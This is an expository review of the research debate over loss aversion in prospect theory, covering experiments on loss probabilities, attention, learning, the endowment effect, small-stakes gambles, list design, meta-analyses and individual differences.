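People may avoid losing without giving each lost dollar extra weight. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, tested whether they dislike the probability of a loss, however small the loss is. In one experiment, 141 students chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes in euros:

| | Outcomes | Chance of losing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
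| LOW | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | 2.13 |
| HIGH | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | 3.63 |

HIGH has the higher average and the smaller worst loss, and it also ranks first under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters. Changing λ hardly affects the ranking. Yet in such choices people tended to prefer the lottery that lost less often. Zeisberger found the same preference when people divided money between lotteries, when they decided how much to invest, and in repeated decisions. It appeared whether people knew the odds or had to learn them from feedback.

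Zeisberger proposes that value jumps at zero, using a model in which:

value = average value of the outcomes + G × chance of winning − L × chance of losing

G is a bonus for winning anything at all, and L is a penalty for losing anything at all. Zeisberger hypothesises that L is larger than G. The choice between LOW and HIGH cannot test this, because LOW wins 50 percentage points more often and loses 50 points less often, so its advantage is ½G + ½L regardless of which is larger. A symmetric gamble can test it, because compared with zero it gains ½G and loses ½L. The even split in 2008 therefore suggests that G and L are about equal, at least for tiny sums. With G and L equal, a sure gain still has an advantage of ½G + ½L over a gamble that may lose, which would explain Seidler's choice results.

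Strong diminishing sensitivity can mimic the jump. With the square-root curve from the 2008 analysis and no loss aversion (λ = 1), LOW is worth 0.55 and HIGH −0.14, because the curve is so steep near zero that the sign of a 1-euro outcome matters a great deal. Zeisberger notes that an exponent of about 0.65 would already make the lotteries equally attractive, but regards such strong curvature as unusual.

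People may also be less averse to the chance of losing when they set prices. Zeisberger cites Diecidue and colleagues (2015), who found no sign of this aversion when they asked people what sure amount they considered equal in value to a lottery. Seidler's results show the same difference between prices and choices.

### Attention without extra weight

Losses can also affect people's bodies and attention without changing what they choose. Yechiam and Hochman describe an experiment in which people chose 60 times, with feedback, between a button that won or lost 1 and a button that won or lost 2. They pressed the safer button 54% of the time, close to the 49% in a version without losses. But their pupils widened more and their hearts beat faster after losses than after equal gains. People who reacted more strongly to losses did not avoid the riskier button more often.

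In another of their experiments, people could avoid losses altogether by taking a sure gain of 1. The alternative was a gamble that also averaged 1, paying 8.5, 6, 3.5, −1.5, −4 or −6.5 with equal probability. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, the gamble would be worth −1.5, yet people chose the sure gain only 48% of the time. The physical response to losses was again stronger.

Yechiam and Hochman conclude that a loss briefly raises attention to the whole task, including its gains. If so, people would choose less randomly and pick the better option more often, but they would show no bias against losses when gains and losses appear together. On this view, a racing heart after a loss is not evidence that people weigh losses more than gains (λ > 1).

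Search behaviour supports the distinction. Lejarraga and Hertwig analysed 198 people from the Technion tournament, each of whom made 100 choices with feedback in each of 12 problems. They measured exploration by how often people switched between buttons, and 63% of people switched more in problems with only losses than in problems with only gains. In mixed problems that offered a sure gain, the people who explored more among losses took the gamble 49% of the time, against 44% for those who explored more among gains. If their extra exploration had reflected loss aversion, they should have gambled less. Lejarraga and Hertwig call this pattern the attention–aversion gap.

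Attention alone does not explain every result. In Barron and Erev's experiment, the possibility of losses made people choose the button with the much higher average payoff less often. Closer attention to average payoffs should have had the opposite effect, so explaining this result also requires diminishing sensitivity or a dislike of frequent losses.

### Unequal learning

A person who weighs gains and losses equally when choosing may still have learned about them unequally. Suppose someone estimates the value of a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose 10. They move their estimate 10% of the way towards the result after each win and 20% of the way after each loss. The estimate settles around −3.3, where the average upward and downward moves cancel. That person will choose a sure zero over the gamble even with λ = 1, because their estimate of the gamble is too low.

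Erdman, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based risk taking is primarily shaped by prior learning*, followed 100 people for 28 days on a task in which choices depended on earlier learning. According to their models, changes in risk-taking came mainly from changes in how people weighed gains and losses when learning, and much less from changes in how they weighed them when deciding. The inferred changes in learning also matched changes in neural and bodily responses to outcomes.

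Learning more from losses than from gains could also produce the stronger loss aversion after sampling. Busch and Pachur name this as a possible mechanism in their 2025 talk, *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?* A model fitted only to the final choices cannot detect it. If people learn more from losses while sampling, the model's estimate of λ will be higher, although the asymmetry arose before they had to choose. Erdman's group studied why risk-taking changes, which leaves open whether the average person learns more from losses than from gains.

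## How strong is the wider case against loss aversion?

Besides gambles, economists and psychologists cite people's reluctance to part with possessions and their tendency to stay with what they already have as evidence for loss aversion. Gal and Rucker (2018) reviewed both kinds of evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. The *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published two replies with the article, and both conceded a good deal.

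Gal and Rucker separate three claims that often go by the same name:

- In the strong version, people have a basic tendency to give losses more weight, though measurement error or special conditions can hide it.
- In the weak version, losses outweigh gains more often than gains outweigh losses.
- In the contextual version, which Gal and Rucker favour, either can weigh more, depending on the situation.

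The strong version of loss aversion is hard to refute because its defenders can attribute any failure to special conditions. In Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, Kahneman found it hard to imagine an experiment that could disprove loss aversion, and defended the idea as useful rather than true. The weak version is also hard to test because, as Collins (2019) points out in *The case against loss aversion*, counting the studies on each side would mostly show which situations researchers had chosen to study.

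Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, call Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated. They think losses weigh more than gains on average, but agree that the effect is less robust and less universal than researchers had assumed. They would rather study what makes it stronger or weaker.

### Possessions and inertia

In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, people given a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while others would pay only about $3 for one. The usual explanation of this endowment effect is that owners experience giving up the mug as a loss.

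Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, offers the simpler explanation that people don't act without a reason. Few people know exactly what a mug is worth to them. If any sum between $3 and $7 seems about as good as the mug, an owner has no reason to sell for less than $7, and a buyer has no reason to pay more than $3.

Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% said they would keep their coin, though swapping was free. So inertia exists, but it may be weak, since most people in an earlier experiment that Gal cites swapped identical items when offered a nickel. Inertia can explain a $4 gap only if people are unsure of a mug's value by about that much.

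In a better test, people can't choose to do nothing. Gal and Rucker told mug owners they would lose their mugs and asked how much they would pay to keep them. They asked other people how much they would pay to buy a mug. If losing a mug matters more than gaining one, the owners should have offered more, but according to Undark the two groups offered similar amounts.

Gal and Rucker also gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When asked whether they wanted to swap, people tended to keep what they had. But when they had to choose actively between the two, about the same proportion picked the pen whichever item they had started with.

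Simonson and Kivetz find these set-ups too artificial to show that the endowment effect involves no loss aversion. Collins notes that some of the related questions were hypothetical, so the participants had nothing to lose. Owners who are told they are about to lose their mug may also think of it as already gone, so keeping it feels like a gain. However, a second research team reported in 2021 that signs of loss aversion disappeared when they asked people what they would pay to keep something they had received. Simonson and Kivetz also accept that the endowment effect has many possible explanations, so it is poor evidence for loss aversion either way.

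Higgins and Liberman (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*, agree that the evidence for loss aversion is weaker than most people think, but defend the role of reference points in prospect theory. They maintain that reference points make people more sensitive to change in both directions. Whether losses or gains matter more depends on the person, the situation and the reference point, which need not be the status quo. If they are right, finding no loss aversion (λ = 1) would leave much of prospect theory intact.

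Gal and Rucker also asked people how they would feel about gaining or losing a mug. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average strength of feeling was 2.71 for gaining one and 1.38 for losing one. Different people answered the two questions, though, and they may have used the scale differently for losses and gains. When McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010) asked the same people to compare losing and gaining $50 or $200, most expected the loss to have more impact. Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) repeated this with small sums and found that people rated the gains as having more impact.

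### Refusing a bet

Inertia could also explain why people turn down bets. Gal asked 133 students how large the possible win would have to be for them to accept a 50% chance of losing $100. The median answer was $500, and fewer than 2% would accept the bet for a possible win of $100.

He also asked them to divide a hypothetical $100 between a safe investment returning 3% and a risky one with an even chance of doubling or losing everything. Of the students, 23% put all the money in the risky investment, 55% split it and 23% put it all in the safe one. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, each dollar in the risky investment is worth −0.63 and each dollar in the safe one +0.03, so loss-averse students should have put nothing in the risky investment.

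Inertia alone doesn't explain this contrast very well, because students would have to see no clear reason to accept an even chance of winning $400 or losing $100. The investment question also told them to assume they had $100 they wanted to invest, so they may have thought of the $100 as money to take risks with.

Repeated choice gives a cleaner test because neither button is the status quo. People tend to repeat their last choice, but that doesn't favour the safer button. Gal and Rucker cite Yechiam and Hochman's review, which found no loss aversion in such tasks. That counts against the strong version of loss aversion, but it can't settle the weak version, which is about the balance across all situations. The 2026 comparisons found more loss aversion after sampling than after description, so it is also risky to generalise from repeated choice to all learning from experience.

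According to the outline by beoutlines (2019), Simonson and Kivetz's main evidence for loss aversion is that people routinely refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Inertia could also contribute to these refusals. Later experiments by Zeif and Yechiam offered people a choice between getting nothing and a hypothetical gamble with the same two-to-one ratio, winning $100 or losing $50. The typical participant took the gamble.

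### Small stakes in described gambles

Most of the remaining dispute is about whether people are loss averse when stakes are small. This question matters because prospect theory applies the same λ to every amount, and because, as Rabin showed, the utility of wealth can't explain caution over a few dollars.

Yechiam (2019), in *Acceptable Losses*, reviewed the early studies of how people value money, including those that Kahneman and Tversky cited in 1979. He argued that very large losses outweighed gains in these studies but smaller losses often did not, and that later authors had described some of the results as loss aversion although the original researchers had not found it.

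Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, replied with data from 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In one sample, 360 European car buyers accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses that could win €6 or lose an amount that rose from €2 to €7. The researchers estimated λ by dividing €6 by the smallest loss a person refused, so someone who would risk €2 but not €3 had a λ of 2.

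The average λ was above 1 in all five samples. Loss aversion was higher in older people and lower, but still present, in people with more relevant knowledge or experience. Buyers who knew more about fuel economy, for example, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. Mrkva and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on the status quo, because experience of owning something should make people more attached to it.

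Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, suspected that the lists themselves produced much of this result. One list offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. A person who rejects everything gets a λ of 10. Accepting one, two or three of the gambles gives 4, 2 or 1, and accepting all four counts as 0. Someone equally likely to stop at any point would average about 3.4 without having any preference at all. (Zeif and Yechiam put the figure at 3.47.)

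They first repeated the original tasks with 400 people online and found loss aversion again. Only 23% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. Showing the gambles in random order rather than in order of increasing loss lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32.

In five further studies with 2,001 people, they also balanced the amounts. For instance, they paired a gain of $6 with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8. The table shows how many people took the symmetric gambles.

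| Even chance of winning or losing | Took the gamble |
|---|---|
| $6 | 51% and 52% in two hypothetical studies, 69% with real payment |
| $10 | 64% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $40 | 35% |
| $100 | 27% and 34% in two studies |

The average λ was between 0.64 and 0.92 in the $6 studies, 1.16 for gambles around $40 and about 1.5 for gambles around $100. Dividing the gain by the smallest refused loss gives the lowest λ that fits a person's choices, so the true values are probably somewhat higher. But underestimating λ can't explain why at least half of the participants took the symmetric gambles at $20 and below.

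Some features of the studies may have encouraged risk-taking. The people who played for real money received $8 to cover their losses, so they couldn't lose their own money. The $10 gamble appeared in a list with losses of up to $60, which may have made it look harmless. Many participants had also taken part in other online experiments.

The caution at $100 is hard for either side to explain. A constant λ can't explain why it appears at $100 and not at $10. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that expected utility theory could, because it predicts more risk aversion as stakes rise. But $100 is still small compared with most people's wealth, so Rabin's argument applies there too.

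The last study also measured the endowment effect. The same people who were neutral about the $6 gamble asked 1.73 times as much to sell a lottery ticket as they would pay to buy one. This gap correlated only weakly (0.17) with a person's reluctance to gamble, compared with 0.55 for the similar measure in Mrkva and colleagues' data. That supports Gal and Rucker's view that the endowment effect is not evidence of loss aversion in general.

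### How a list can create loss aversion

Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, had already shown that measured loss aversion depends on the range of amounts people see. Suppose a list of gambles pairs every gain with every loss, with gains spread evenly up to $40 and losses spread evenly up to $20. If people judge an amount by how it ranks among the others they have seen, a gain of $20 and a loss of $10 will feel equally large, because each is in the middle of its range. People will then be indifferent to an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, and a researcher will conclude that λ is 2.

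Half of the gambles offer a gain more than twice the loss, so someone who accepts the better half will look loss averse. A person with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and no curvature would accept three quarters of the gambles. When Walasek and Stewart gave gains and losses the same range, loss aversion disappeared, and when losses went up to $40 and gains only to $20, it reversed.

André and de Langhe (2021) objected that each group had faced different gambles. When they compared only the gambles that all groups had seen, the effect disappeared. They argue that the range distorts the estimate of λ without changing how people value losses. If so, estimates from lopsided lists would still be unreliable.

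There is also some evidence that the other gambles in a list change people's choices. Of the roughly 33 people who saw the $6 symmetric gamble first in the random-order version of the original list, 53% accepted it. That is a small group, but Ert and Erev also found that people's willingness to take the same gamble depended on the alternatives in the list.

### A measurement without lists

Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, criticise the sceptics' method because indifference to a symmetric gamble need not mean that gains and losses count equally. Under the 1992 version of prospect theory, people may put less weight on an even chance of losing than on an even chance of winning. If those weights were 0.4 and 0.5, someone with a λ of 1.25 would be indifferent to the gamble.

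They therefore measured λ in a way that removes the weights. With 122 students in Rotterdam, each answering a series of hypothetical choices, the procedure for small stakes was:

1. Find the loss L that makes an even chance of winning €10 or losing L exactly as good as nothing. The weighted value of the gain then equals the weighted value of the loss.
2. Find the sure gain that is as good as an even chance of €10 or nothing. Its value equals the weighted value of the €10.
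3. Find the sure loss that is as bad as an even chance of losing L or nothing. Its value equals the weighted value of losing L.

The sure gain and the sure loss must therefore be equally strong. If they are €4 and €3, a lost euro counts for a third more than a gained one, and λ is 1.33. The median λ was 1.24. Another 144 students answered the same questions with amounts 200 times as large, and their median was 1.35, not significantly different. When the students didn't know the odds, the medians were 1.33 and 1.44.

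This is good evidence that some people are loss averse at small stakes, but the point about weights doesn't show that there is loss aversion in the sceptics' data. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon acknowledge that the two weights are usually close on average. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the weight is slightly higher for losses, so a person indifferent to a symmetric gamble would have a λ of about 0.93.

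The two sets of experiments also differ in the raw choices. In Rotterdam, 76% of students refused an even chance of winning or losing €10, while 36% of participants in Zeif and Yechiam's study refused the same bet for $10. The Rotterdam students may have been cautious in general, since 68% also preferred a sure €5 to an even chance of €10 or nothing. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon also point out that the students made many choices without feedback, which Ert and Erev found can lead people to avoid losses.

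### The meta-analyses

Pooling the studies has not settled the matter, because the average depends on which ones researchers include.

| Analysis | Evidence | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles in several fields | 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102) |
| Walasek and colleagues | 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses | 1.31 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Brown and colleagues' data, for equal-sized gains and losses in no fixed order | 1.07, not significantly above 1 |

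*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) draws on the broadest set of estimates. Its average therefore represents what researchers published between 1992 and 2017, but it also carries over any bias in the usual methods. Eric Johnson, one of Mrkva's co-authors, cited an earlier version of the paper to Undark in defence of loss aversion, and argued that explaining each effect separately leaves a "zoo of partial explanations". Gal objected that the analysis combines effects with different causes.

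*A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) covered a much narrower set of studies. Zeif and Yechiam count 19 and say that only six found significant loss aversion. They attribute the gap between the two averages to differences in the literature covered, the tasks and the versions of prospect theory that researchers fitted.

The 1.07 comes from a 2025 re-analysis by Yechiam and Zeif, which *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) summarises. The re-analysis bears most directly on the argument about lists because it uses the same data as the highest estimate. If it is right, almost all the loss aversion in that estimate comes from studies with unequal amounts or a fixed order. However, Brown and colleagues found that few of the design features they recorded were strongly related to λ. Studies with balanced gambles may also differ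 in other ways, such as using smaller stakes, so the lists may not explain the whole drop to 1.07.

Publication bias could push the averages up. Simonson and Kivetz, who believe in loss aversion, say that reviewers demand stronger evidence from people who challenge it than from those who assume it.

### Who is loss averse?

An average λ near 1 could mean that most people are neutral, or that many are loss averse and about as many are the opposite. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found the second pattern in three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans, with real payments. Colin Camerer co-authored both this paper and the meta-analysis that produced the 1.955 estimate.

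Researchers offered 1,000 people a choice between nothing and a gamble with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The gamble loses money on average, yet 60% took it, compared with only 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists they surveyed had predicted that about 30% of each group would take it.

The Americans in the survey were not keen on risk in general. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Random answers can't fully explain the result either, since they would produce an acceptance rate of 50%.

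The researchers then estimated λ for each person with a method that picks each question based on earlier answers and allows for mistakes. People with a λ below 1, whom they call loss tolerant, made up 57%, 47% and 55% of the three representative samples, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% of matching student samples. Across 11 earlier studies, most of them in laboratories, an average of 33% of people were loss tolerant.

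Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to gamble, held more of their assets in shares and had fewer financial assets overall, so the measure seems to reflect how people actually handle money.

Mrkva and colleagues also studied large samples of American households and found loss aversion on average. Chapman and colleagues suggest that methods like Mrkva's exaggerate loss aversion because they include few or no gambles that only a loss-tolerant person would accept. The difference between students and the public can't explain why sceptics found little loss aversion among students at the Technion, but it means that a λ estimated from students may be too high for the whole population.
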